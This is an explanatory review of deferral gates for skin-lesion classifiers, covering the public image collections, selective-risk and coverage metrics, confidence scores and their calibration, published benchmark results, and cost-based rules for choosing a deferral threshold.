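# Deferring uncertain cases in skin-lesion classifiers: deferral rates, coverage and reliability for the rarest classes

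## What a deferral gate does and which numbers describe it

A skin-lesion classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture of a mark on the skin and returns one diagnosis from a fixed list. A deferral gate is a rule added to the classifier that determines, for each picture, whether to accept its answer or send the case to a clinician. The gate is meant to accept the classifier's correct answers and send most of the cases it gets wrong to clinicians.

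The mistakes that a gate should catch differ greatly in the harm they do. Melanoma has the highest mortality of any skin cancer, and early detection is the best predictor of survival (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, 2022). If a classifier labels a melanoma as a naevus (an ordinary mole), the patient may go home while the cancer keeps growing. The opposite mistake leads to a biopsy and some worry. The harm from confusing one cancer with another usually falls between these two. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, point out that clinicians may treat melanoma and basal cell carcinoma differently and on different timescales, so the label "malignant" alone is often not enough to act on.

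### Three collections of images

Research on these gates relies on a few public image collections, and many of the published numbers make sense only if the reader knows what those collections contain.

HAM10000 holds 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions. Dermoscopy means viewing the skin through a magnifying lens, with a fluid or polarising filters to remove surface reflection. Combalia and colleagues put expert dermatologists' accuracy on melanoma at about 71% with the naked eye and 90% with a dermatoscope. Tschandl and colleagues gathered the images over twenty years from a university hospital in Vienna, where many patients have large numbers of naevi and a personal or family history of melanoma, and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, where the typical patient has severe sun damage. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the images, and the other labels are based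 on follow-up, expert consensus or microscopy of the living skin.

The collection has seven classes: naevi, melanoma, benign keratoses (a group of harmless growths), basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer), actinic keratoses (scaly patches of sun damage that can progress to invasive squamous cell carcinoma), vascular lesions, and dermatofibromas (harmless fibrous lumps).

ISIC 2019 is the dataset of a public competition that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration ran in 2019. Its 25,331 training images combine HAM10000 with images from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) describes the Barcelona source as deliberately difficult, with lesions on nails and mucosa, lesions too large for the dermoscope's aperture, and lesions with little pigment. The 8,238 test images come from Vienna and Barcelona again, and from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden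 and Argentina. No lesion appears in both the training and the test set, but a classifier trained on HAM10000 and tested on ISIC 2019 is still tested on some images from a hospital that supplied its training data. This makes the test easier than the phrase "external dataset" suggests.

The test set also contains diagnoses that the training set lacks. ISIC (2019) asked competitors to recognise these as "none of the others". The median accuracy on this group across all submissions was 1%, and the 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of these images as malignant. Those algorithms are now seven years old, but the difficulty comes from the set-up, because a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses must pick one of them.

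*PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020) differs most from the other two. It contains 2,298 images of 1,641 lesions from 1,373 patients in rural Espírito Santo, Brazil. The images are clinical photographs taken with various smartphones, without a dermatoscope, and they vary in resolution and lighting. Most of the patients descend from European immigrants and have spent long working days in the sun.

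*AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis* gives the class counts for ISIC 2019's training images. For the test images, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) give the counts of the seven HAM10000 diagnoses in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* gives the number of test images with a diagnosis that classifiers were not trained on. The 165 squamous cell carcinomas in the test column are the images left after subtracting these test counts from the test total.

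| Diagnosis | HAM10000 | ISIC 2019, training | ISIC 2019, test | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 6,705 | 12,875 | 2,495 | 244 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 4,522 | 1,327 | 52 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 2,624 | 660 | 235 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 3,323 | 975 | 845 |
| Actinic keratosis | 327 | 867 | 374 | 730 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 253 | 104 | – |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 239 | 91 | – |
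| Squamous cell carcinoma | – | 628 | 165 | 192 |
| Diagnosis absent from training | – | – | 2,047 | – |
| Total | 10,015 | 25,331 | 8,238 | 2,298 |

Which classes are rare depends on the clinic. Naevi make up two thirds of HAM10000 and about a tenth of PAD-UFES-20, while actinic keratoses make up 3% and 32%. HAM10000 also counts Bowen's disease, an early form of squamous cell carcinoma, with the actinic keratoses, whereas PAD-UFES-20 counts it with the squamous cell carcinomas. Anyone who moves a classifier between the two has to decide how to handle this difference. Akhtar and Tanveer tested on 2,106 images from PAD-UFES-20, which is exactly the number in the full collection minus its 192 squamous cell carcinomas.

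The small classes also limit what any test can establish. If a system got all 52 melanoma images in PAD-UFES-20 right, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5.6%, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, which they are not if several show the same lesion.

Another limitation is that the image collections used to measure deferral rates exclude some ambiguous lesions. Tschandl and colleagues left out lesions with an ambiguous pathology report, such as one that favoured a naevus but could not rule out an early melanoma. Pacheco and colleagues removed inconclusive biopsies, and the ISIC 2019 organisers excluded borderline lesions of the naevus and melanoma family. These exclusions are sensible because a benchmark needs a right answer for every image, but they remove some of the cases for which a clinic would most want a gate. Deferral rates measured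 on these collections are therefore probably lower than they would be in ordinary practice.

### The gate as a pair of functions

Overall accuracy is a poor guide when classes are this unequal (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*). A program that labelled every image in HAM10000 "naevus" would be 66.9% accurate and would never detect a cancer. The ISIC 2019 competition therefore ranked its entries by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers for each diagnosis, averaged across all diagnoses. By that measure the "naevus" program scores one seventh, or 14.3%. The best competition entry scored 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones.

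A gate changes which cases enter such a calculation, so it needs measures of its own. The field that supplies them is selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, write a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The first function, f, is the ordinary classifier. The second, g, looks at an image x and returns 1 to accept the classifier's answer or 0 to withhold it. In practice g nearly always compares a confidence score s(x), a number that ranks images from safest to least safe, with a threshold γ:

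g(x) = 1 if s(x) > γ, and 0 otherwise.

Two quantities then describe the pair. The acceptance rate is the share of all cases that the gate lets through. As an average (E) over the cases that the system meets, it is

acceptance rate = E[g(x)].

The deferral rate is one minus this. The selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases only:

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

Here y is the true diagnosis, and ℓ is 1 when the classifier's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. On a finite test set, the formula gives the number of wrong accepted answers divided by the number of accepted answers.

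The acceptance rate requires no diagnoses, so a clinic can track it from the first day. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses this property to raise an alarm when incoming images stop resembling earlier ones. Selective risk is harder to track because it requires the true diagnoses of accepted cases, which no clinician has looked at. It also treats all errors alike, because ℓ adds one to the count for a missed melanoma and one for a naevus mistaken for a benign keratosis.

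In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject a case rather than classify it, given the penalties for errors and rejections. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed the theory of the pair (f, g) and the trade-off between its two measures in 2010. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the approach to deep neural networks, using confidence scores from an already trained network.

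### A thousand lesions, and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 lesions and gets 94% right. Its gate defers 200 and accepts the other 800. The classifier is right on 98% of the accepted lesions.

The acceptance rate is therefore 80%, the deferral rate 20% and the selective risk 2%. The classifier makes 60 errors, 16 among the accepted cases and 44 among the deferred ones. Deferring a fifth of the cases thus catches nearly three quarters of the errors, but it also sends clinicians 156 lesions that the classifier had classified correctly. The 16 accepted errors are silent failures, wrong answers that pass the gate because their confidence scores are high.

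These figures apply to one threshold setting. A stricter setting would defer more cases and, if the confidence score is informative, leave fewer errors among the rest. The risk-coverage curve shows the results for every setting. It starts with only the highest-confidence case accepted, then adds the others in descending order of confidence until all 1,000 are included. Each point shows the acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the selective risk on the vertical axis.

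At the right-hand end of the curve, where the gate accepts every case, the selective risk equals the classifier's overall error rate, here 6%, whatever the score. The rest of the curve depends on the score. With an uninformative score, about 6% of accepted cases would be wrong at any acceptance rate, so the curve would be roughly flat. A perfect score would rank all 940 correct answers above all 60 wrong ones, so the curve would stay at zero up to an acceptance rate of 94% and then climb. The example's gate, with a selective risk of 2% at an acceptance rate of 80%, lies between these two.

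The curves of two gates can cross, so a comparison at one acceptance rate may not hold at the rate a clinic can manage. The far left of a curve is unreliable because a single error among the first twenty accepted cases gives a selective risk of 5%. A better curve may also come entirely from a better classifier rather than a better gate. Heng and Soh therefore hold the classifier f fixed in their experiments, so any gain must come from the score.

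The totals in the example mainly leave out the diagnoses. Every figure given so far would be the same whether the 16 silent failures were all naevi labelled as benign keratoses, which would cause slight harm, or all melanomas labelled as naevi. The totals do not show how many of the 1,000 lesions were melanomas, what share of those melanomas the gate accepted, or how well clinicians read the 200 cases they received. The risk-coverage curve does not show this either, because it is calculated from the same error count, which is not broken down by diagnosis.

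### Prediction sets and the other meaning of "coverage"

Besides giving one diagnosis or none, a system can return a prediction set, a list of the diagnoses that remain plausible, such as "melanoma or naevus". Systems commonly set the length of the list by conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled cases to choose a cut-off so that the lists contain the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate. Akhtar and Tanveer combine such lists with a gate, so that each image receives a single diagnosis, a list of several, or a deferral. An empty list counts as a deferral, since no diagnosis has passed the cut-off.

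For a system of this kind "wrong" means that the true diagnosis is missing from the list. Writing C(x) for the prediction set,

accepted coverage = (accepted cases with y in C(x)) / (accepted cases).

If every set holds exactly one diagnosis, accepted coverage is one minus the selective risk, so the example's gate has an accepted coverage of 98%.

"Coverage" has two meanings in this field. Heng and Soh and Bar-Shalom and colleagues, like the rest of the selective-classification literature, use it for the share of cases that the gate accepts, which is also its meaning in "risk-coverage curve". Akhtar and Tanveer, like the rest of the conformal literature, use it for the share of prediction sets that contain the correct diagnosis. A claim of "95% coverage" can thus mean that the gate sends one case in twenty to clinicians, or that one prediction set in twenty omits the correct diagnosis. The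 first describes workload and the second reliability, and a system can do well on either while failing on the other. This section therefore calls the first "acceptance rate" and the second "accepted coverage".

Accepted coverage is an average, and the larger classes dominate it. Worst-class accepted coverage corrects for this by taking the same share separately for the accepted cases of each true diagnosis and using the lowest. The gap between the two can be very wide. In one of their tests on ISIC 2019, Akhtar and Tanveer applied a standard conformal method without any deferral. The prediction sets contained the true diagnosis for 99.0% of naevi but only 21.1% of actinic keratoses. Weighted by the class counts, the overall figure is about 91%, which gives no sign of the low coverage for actinic keratoses.

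The worst-class figure is noisy, so it means little without the number of cases behind it. A minimum over several classes tends to come from whichever small class scored low by chance. A HAM10000 test split in the same work contains only 20 dermatofibromas, so each one moves the class's coverage by five percentage points.

A system can also score 100% on both accepted coverage and worst-class accepted coverage without using the image. It only has to return the full set every time, meaning a prediction set that lists every diagnosis the system can predict. That set always contains the true diagnosis of a lesion from any of those classes, so coverage is 100% overall and within each class. The only exceptions are lesions with a diagnosis outside those classes, like the 2,047 in the ISIC 2019 test set, and Akhtar and Tanveer exclude such cases when they compute coverage.

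On ISIC 2019, a standard conformal method paired with CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images to text, reached 100% accepted coverage overall and in every class. It did so by listing an average of 7.00 of the seven diagnoses per image.

So a coverage figure needs a measure of usefulness beside it. The full-set rate, the share of accepted cases that receive the complete list, is one. The autonomous informative rate goes further and counts deferrals too:

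autonomous informative rate = (cases accepted with a set smaller than the full set) / (all cases).

Deferring a case lowers the autonomous informative rate, as does accepting it without ruling out any diagnosis. The rate doesn't measure whether the shorter list includes the correct diagnosis, so a system that picked a single diagnosis at random for every image would reach 100%. One method in the same comparison reached 100% on ISIC 2019, but its worst-class accepted coverage, averaged over four models, was 19%.

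For the 1,000 lesions, with a single diagnosis for each accepted case, the autonomous informative rate is 80% and the full-set rate is zero. The worst-class accepted coverage cannot be calculated from these totals. It could be close to 98% if the 16 silent failures are spread over 600 accepted naevi, but it is zero if they are the only melanomas the gate accepted.

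## Choosing the score that decides which cases to defer

If a clinic defers 20% of 1,000 lesions, the confidence score determines which 200 go to a clinician and therefore how many errors remain among the other 800. Most scores are short calculations on numbers the classifier already produces, but others need several networks or a store of reference images.

### How the scores work

A neural network first turns an image into a long list of numbers, its features, and then combines these into one number per diagnosis, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

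p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any diagnosis, and it is usually what people mean by a classifier's "confidence". It needs no extra computation, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), a study of confident errors, still uses it as the standard baseline. The score is low when the classifier splits the probability among several diagnoses. It is high when a melanoma looks so much like the naevi in the training set that the classifier assigns most of the probability to "naevus", so the score does not flag that error.

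Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and about 1.95 (ln 7) when seven diagnoses share it equally, so an entropy gate defers the images with the highest values. The logit margin is the top logit minus the runner-up, so it depends only on the two leading diagnoses.

These scores can rank the same two lesions differently. Suppose the classifier gives lesion A a 60% probability of melanoma and a 40% probability of naevus. For lesion B it also gives melanoma 60%, but splits the other 40% evenly among the six remaining diagnoses. The maximum probability is 0.60 for both. Entropy is 0.67 for A and 1.39 for B, so an entropy gate defers B first. The logit margin is 0.41 for A and 2.20 for B, so a margin gate defers A first. If the probabilities are accurate, a melanoma diagnosis has a 40% chance of being wrong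 for either lesion, so the maximum probability is right to tie them. With only two classes, such as benign and malignant, all three scores rank the images in the same order.

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, each time with a random part switched off, and averages the probabilities. The entropy of this average is the average entropy of the single passes plus a term that measures how much the passes differ. If every pass gives 50% melanoma and 50% naevus, the second term is zero and the image itself is ambiguous. If half the passes give melanoma with certainty and the other half naevus, the average is still 50–50, but all of the entropy comes from the second term. Researchers call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and they treat the second as a sign that the network was trained on too few similar images.

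A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar images, and averaging them also usually makes the classifier more accurate. However, every network has to be trained and run, which takes more computation than a single network. Networks trained on the same images can also learn the same mistake, in which case the ensemble makes a wrong prediction with high confidence.

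The energy score, ln Σ_k exp(z_k), measures the overall size of the logits but not how far one diagnosis leads the others. It comes from research on detecting images unlike the training data, which tend to produce low logits. A lesion with logits of 9 for melanoma, 9 for naevus and 0 for the other five diagnoses has an energy score of 9.7, although the classifier is evenly split between melanoma and naevus. A lesion with a logit of 6 for naevus and 0 for every other diagnosis scores only 6.0, although its maximum probability is 98.5%. A rule that defers the lowest energy scores first would therefore defer the second lesion before the first.

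Distance scores use the features instead of the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average features of the nearest diagnosis, allowing for how much those features normally vary. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to the closest training images. Both can flag a blurred photograph or a disease missing from the training set, but they will miss a melanoma whose features lie in the middle of the naevi.

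### Ranking and calibration

A gate needs a score that is lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance. Calibration, by contrast, means that confidence matches accuracy, so 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

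A score can be well calibrated but rank cases poorly, or the reverse. If a classifier that is right on 94% of lesions gave every lesion 94% confidence, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help decide which lesions to defer. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulates the opposite case with two models that give identical answers to 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence is the true probability p of being right, and the second's is 0.9 + 0.1p, which is never below 90%. The calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but the AUROC was 0.82 for both because the second formula leaves the cases in the same order.

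Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve a gate with a fixed deferral rate. The gate defers the 20% of cases with the lowest scores, so if the scores change but their order doesn't, it defers the same cases and lets the same errors through. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, split the gap between a real gate and a perfectly ordered one into five sources, one of which is ranking error. They conclude that order-preserving recalibration does little to close the gap and that better gates need scores that reorder the cases.

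Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides all logits by one constant. This preserves the ranking of cases by maximum probability when there are two classes but can change it when there are more, although Bernhardt and colleagues treat it as harmless to the ranking. For example, lesions A and B both have a maximum probability of 0.60, but at a temperature of 2, A's falls to 0.55 and B's to 0.33. Ranking by logit margin gives the same order at any temperature.

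Calibration still matters if a clinician will read the score, or if the deferral rule uses a fixed probability threshold, such as "defer anything below 90%". With a fixed threshold, recalibrating the classifier changes the deferral rate.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

Bernhardt and colleagues also tested nine scores on six medical image collections: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None contained skin images. They kept the network design and the use of dropout in training the same wherever they could, and trained each network five times. No score consistently beat the maximum softmax probability. Ensembles raised accuracy, for example from 83.8% to 85.3% on colon tissue, but did not consistently rank the remaining errors better. A score based on relative distances in feature space did badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays,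 where the classes overlapped in that space.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested whether the result holds when the images change. They used six image collections, only one of them medical (lymph-node tissue). The tests covered ordinary held-out images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. Softmax scores, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, were the best or close to it on all but the new classes.

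They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. For a vision transformer trained on house numbers and then shown photographs of animals and vehicles, the Mahalanobis distance had an average selective risk of 4.9%, against 5.3% for softmax. On unfamiliar subtypes of known classes in another collection, its average risk was 15.8%, against 7.0% for softmax. A distance score may therefore be worth adding for diagnoses absent from training, but it is a poor replacement for softmax on familiar ones.

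The lymph-node results are more mixed than the overall result. With a convolutional network, a score from a small second network trained to predict errors had half the AURC of softmax on familiar images, 0.5% against 1.0%. With the vision transformer, Monte Carlo dropout was slightly better than plain softmax on familiar tissue but far worse on the shifted test, with an AURC of 30.4% against 6.3%. Jaeger and colleagues warn that results on this collection vary a lot between training runs. Still, a clinic that had chosen dropout based on familiar images alone would have made a poor choice for shifted ones.

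Bernhardt and colleagues avoid AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, because it rewards a more accurate classifier as well as a better deferral score. Jaeger and colleagues prefer it for that reason, since a classifier that makes fewer errors leaves fewer to detect. The right measure depends on the decision, because AURC suits a choice between complete systems, while AUROC on a fixed classifier shows whether the score itself has improved.

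Jaeger and colleagues also found an easily fixed rounding error. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which leaves the most confident cases tied. On one collection, this cut the AUROC with the vision transformer from 0.949 to 0.859. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic restored the order.

### Skin lesions in 2026

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, ran the comparison that both benchmarks lacked. They pooled 92,092 skin images from 18 sources, set aside 3,289 with an indeterminate diagnosis, and tested on 5,920 of the rest. They compared six versions of one network design: a plain softmax baseline, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of five, a distance-based method called DUQ, and DropConnect and Flipout, which both randomise the network's weights. The table gives the results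 for telling malignant from non-malignant lesions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 91.1% | 0.035 | 0.881 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.6% | 0.013 | 0.889 | 0.012 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.043 | 0.877 | 0.014 |
| DropConnect | 92.7% | 0.057 | 0.885 | 0.014 |
| DUQ | 90.9% | 0.033 | 0.879 | 0.017 |
| Flipout | 86.8% | 0.020 | 0.842 | 0.034 |

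Excluding Flipout, the AUROCs are within 0.012 of each other. Each is based on roughly 400 to 550 errors, and a rough calculation gives a standard error between 0.005 and 0.01, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Monte Carlo dropout has a better AURC than the baseline but a slightly lower AUROC, so its advantage comes from accuracy. Calibration error varies more than fourfold and does not track AUROC. DropConnect has the worst calibration but the second-best AUROC, while Flipout has the lowest AUROC despite being the second-best calibrated. These skin-lesion results largely support the 2022 finding that the more complex methods improve accuracy and calibration more than they improve the ranking of cases.

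Ranking cases by uncertainty is still useful. When Koole and colleagues used the deep ensemble to defer the most uncertain 20% of cases, the error rate fell from 7.4% across all cases to 2.5% among the rest. The clinician received about 320 of the 438 errors, along with about 860 correct answers, and about 118 errors were not deferred.

The six versions also failed on the same images. Koole and colleagues graded each image by how many of the other methods misclassified it. Entropy rose with this grade, except on the images that all the others got wrong, where entropy dropped and overconfidence peaked. The methods also agreed closely on which images were uncertain, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91 for the malignancy task, so swapping one for another is unlikely to catch these confident errors. One possible cause is that the network learned to treat a clinician's measurement marker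 as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Nearly all the non-malignant lesions with very low entropy had such a marker beside them, though Koole and colleagues noticed this by eye and did not measure it.

The same data give reason to doubt the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. On identical images, disagreement between passes made up 39% of the entropy under Monte Carlo dropout, 16% in the deep ensemble and almost none under Flipout. If the split described the lesions, it should not depend so heavily on the method. Jaeger and colleagues had also found that the two parts did not behave as expected from their names.

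These results all come from one network design, tested on images from the same sources as the training images. A score can rank cases well on such images but poorly on images from other sources. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), a study of retinal photographs, a softmax threshold set for 95% accuracy gave 94.7% on data similar to the training data, but 85.0% and 66.5% on two outside collections.

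### What an ensemble's deferral figures leave out

Khan and Ahmad (2026), in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, report one of the clearest gains from deferral. Their system, CUDE, tries to separate the features of the lesion from those of the picture, such as hairs, rulers and reflections. It passes them to three networks that use Monte Carlo dropout, and a fourth network combines the outputs into an amount of evidence e_k for each of eight diagnoses. Uncertainty is then

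U = 8 / Σ_k (e_k + 1),

which equals 1 when there is no evidence at all and shrinks as evidence for any diagnosis accumulates. Like energy, it reflects the total and not the lead of one diagnosis over another.

Khan and Ahmad set aside a fifth of the ISIC 2019 training images for testing. Accuracy was 89.7% on all cases, 93.2% after deferring the most uncertain 10% and 95.1% after deferring 20%. They describe the 89.7% as balanced accuracy in one place and as plain accuracy in another, so it may not be comparable with the other two figures. The next table gives the share of accepted cases of each cancer that CUDE labelled as something else.

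| Diagnosis | No deferral | 10% deferred | 20% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 13.8% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 14.3% | 10.6% | 7.9% |

Every row improves, but the table does not show how many cancers the gate deferred, and a deferred melanoma drops out of the calculation whether or not CUDE had labelled it correctly. The test set should hold about 904 melanomas, of which CUDE missed about 125. After deferring 10% of cases, the gate could reach a miss rate of 9.2% by deferring 46 melanomas, all of them misses, and letting 79 other misses through. It could also reach that rate if all 507 deferred cases were melanomas, most of them correctly labelled, and 37 misses got through. The actual number of deferred melanomas is somewhere between 46 and 507, and both the workload and the number of silent failures depend on it.

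The results are also uncertain because some classes are small. With about 126 squamous cell carcinomas in the test set, the 95% interval around the starting sensitivity of 85.7% is roughly 79% to 91%. Khan and Ahmad report deferral only with CUDE's own uncertainty score, so it is unclear whether the same system's maximum softmax probability would have worked as well. The full calculation took 418 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for an ordinary ensemble of five networks.

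Khan and Ahmad set CUDE's thresholds on separate validation images to defer 10% and 20% of cases. By contrast, in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification*, Islam and Ferdouse (2026) give no reason for their two cut-offs. They accept an answer from their three-network ensemble if its entropy is below 1.0 and its top probability is at least 0.7. They report 96% accuracy on the 1,508 HAM10000 images that pass, but not the accuracy before filtering. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. If they settled on the cut-offs after seeing the test results, the 96% is too high.

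Some of the missing figures can be reconstructed from the test set, which is a fifth of HAM10000 with the class shares preserved, or about 2,003 images. The gate therefore deferred about a quarter of all cases, a third of the melanomas and 22% of the naevi. Of the 150 melanomas it accepted, the ensemble labelled 10 as naevi. The entropy rule has almost no effect. With seven diagnoses, entropy cannot reach 1.0 when the top probability exceeds about 0.75, so the rule can only add deferrals for images with a top probability between 0.70 and 0.75.

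In *MelanomaNet*, Ilyosbekov (2025) flags any lesion with entropy above 0.5, again without giving a reason for the cut-off. A cut-off like this does not carry over from one system to another. In Koole and colleagues' five-class task, average entropy on the same test images was 0.05 with DropConnect and 0.46 with Flipout, so a cut-off of 0.5 would produce very different deferral rates.

### Likelihood ratios for shifted images

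Heng and Soh approach the choice of score from statistical theory. They treat the gate as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about an image or that it is wrong. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for such a test is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x),

where p_c describes how images that the classifier gets right are distributed, and p_w does the same for those it gets wrong. Among all gates that defer the same share of correct answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. Any score that puts images in the same order is equally good, which again makes order the thing that matters.

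Nobody knows p_c and p_w exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate them from distances. Their scores compare an image's distance to training images that the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong, whereas an ordinary distance score measures how far the image lies from the training data as a whole. Δ-MDS uses Mahalanobis distances and Δ-KNN uses nearest neighbours. They then add the logit margin to either score.

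They tested these scores on photographs of a thousand kinds of everyday objects, mixed with sketches, corrupted pictures and other altered versions. Their normalised AURC removes the effect of the classifier's accuracy, and 0 means a perfect ordering of cases while 1 means a random one. With CLIP as the classifier, the maximum softmax probability averaged 0.39, the logit margin 0.20, and Δ-KNN plus the margin 0.16. Energy scored 1.15, which is worse than random. With a conventionally trained classifier, on the four test sets that cover all thousand classes, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.26, the margin 0.17 and the best combination 0.16.

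These results weaken the claim that no score beats softmax, but most of the gain comes from the margin, which needs no reference images. The gain may also be smaller on skin lesions, because seven classes allow fewer ways to spread the leftover probability than a thousand do. In a test on product reviews, the margin did slightly worse than softmax.

The distance part is also harder to use for rare diagnoses, because it needs examples of the classifier's mistakes. If a classifier gets 90% of HAM10000's dermatofibromas right, there are only about a dozen errors to learn from. When Heng and Soh cut their reference data to 1%, roughly a dozen images per class, Δ-MDS plus the margin rose from 0.20 to 0.64 on the unaltered photographs. Δ-KNN plus the margin rose only from 0.19 to 0.23, so it is the safer candidate for a skin-lesion gate, though Heng and Soh tested neither on medical images.

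### Comparing scores on held-out errors

A fair comparison computes every candidate score from the same classifier and on the same labelled images, none of which were used in training. The candidates should include the maximum softmax probability and the logit margin, because both can be computed directly from the classifier's outputs. Selective risk at the deferral rate the clinic can handle is a better basis for comparison than AURC, which averages over acceptance rates that nobody will use. The chosen score should then be measured again on other images, because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck.

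Comparing scores requires knowing, for each diagnosis, how many errors each score deferred, how many it let through, and what share of all cases it sent to the clinician. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares ten deferral rules on a task in which some classes count as critical. When 80% of all cases were accepted, the entropy rule deferred 42.1% of the critical ones. With a score based only on uncertainty about the critical classes, fewer critical cases were deferred and fewer of the accepted ones were missed, but there were slightly more errors overall. Deferring many dangerous lesions is fine if clinicians have time to read them well. None of these scores accounts for whether they do, though rules trained on clinicians' decisions are meant to.

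The intervals should describe the difference between two scores on the same images, because much of the noise is common to both. One way to get them is to resample the patients many times, keeping each patient's images together, and recalculate the difference each time. Suppose a classifier mislabels 125 melanomas and, at the same deferral rate, score A defers 70 of them and score B defers 60. If A alone deferred 20 and B alone deferred 10, a split at least this uneven would arise about one time in ten even if the scores were equally good. For the rarest diagnoses, there may be too few cases to tell any of the candidate scores apart. A score that defers all five of a classifier's dermatofibroma errors could still have a true deferral rate for such errors as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

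When the interval for the difference in performance between two scores includes zero, the cheaper score is the sensible choice. Money for a larger ensemble may then be better spent on confirmed diagnoses of the rare classes.

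## Setting the deferral threshold

Once a clinic has chosen a score, it has to choose the cut-off at which the gate stops accepting the classifier's answer. It can base the cut-off on how harmful each kind of mistake is, how many cases its clinicians can read, or the highest error rate it will tolerate among accepted cases. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best gate in all three situations ranks images by expected loss and defers those above a cut-off. Expected loss is the average harm from acting on the classifier's answer, given the true probability of each diagnosis. The three approaches differ in where they put the cut-off and in what they leave free to vary. A fourth approach, conformal prediction, controls how often a list of diagnoses contains the right one, so the clinic needs another rule to turn each list into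 a decision.

### Costs of mistakes and reviews

Chow's rule, which *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces back to 1957, compares the expected cost of every available action and picks the cheapest. Suppose a lesion is either a melanoma, with probability p, or benign. A missed melanoma costs a, an unnecessary excision costs b, a review by a clinician costs d, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are then

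- a·p for sending the patient home,
- b·(1 − p) for excising the lesion,
- d for a review.

Sending the patient home is cheaper than a review when p is below d/a. Excision is cheaper than a review when p is above 1 − d/b. The gate should therefore defer when

d/a < p < 1 − d/b.

As an invented example, suppose a clinic would accept 20 unnecessary excisions to avoid missing one melanoma, and considers a review 0.3 times as bad as an unnecessary excision. The gate then defers every lesion with a melanoma probability between 1.5% (0.3/20) and 70% (1 − 0.3).

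A lesion with a 3% probability of melanoma falls inside this band. The classifier calls it benign with 97% confidence, so a gate with a 90% confidence threshold accepts that answer. But sending the patient home has an expected cost of 0.6, twice the cost of a review. At a melanoma probability of 75%, the confidence gate instead defers the lesion, while the cost rule has it excised at an expected cost of 0.25. Raising the confidence threshold to 98.5% would defer the 3% lesion, but it would also send nearly every lesion that the classifier calls melanoma to a clinician. A plain confidence gate matches Chow's rule only when the two mistakes cost the same. If each mistake costs 1 and a review costs 0.3, the band runs from 30% to 70%, which is the same as deferring whenever confidence is below 70%.

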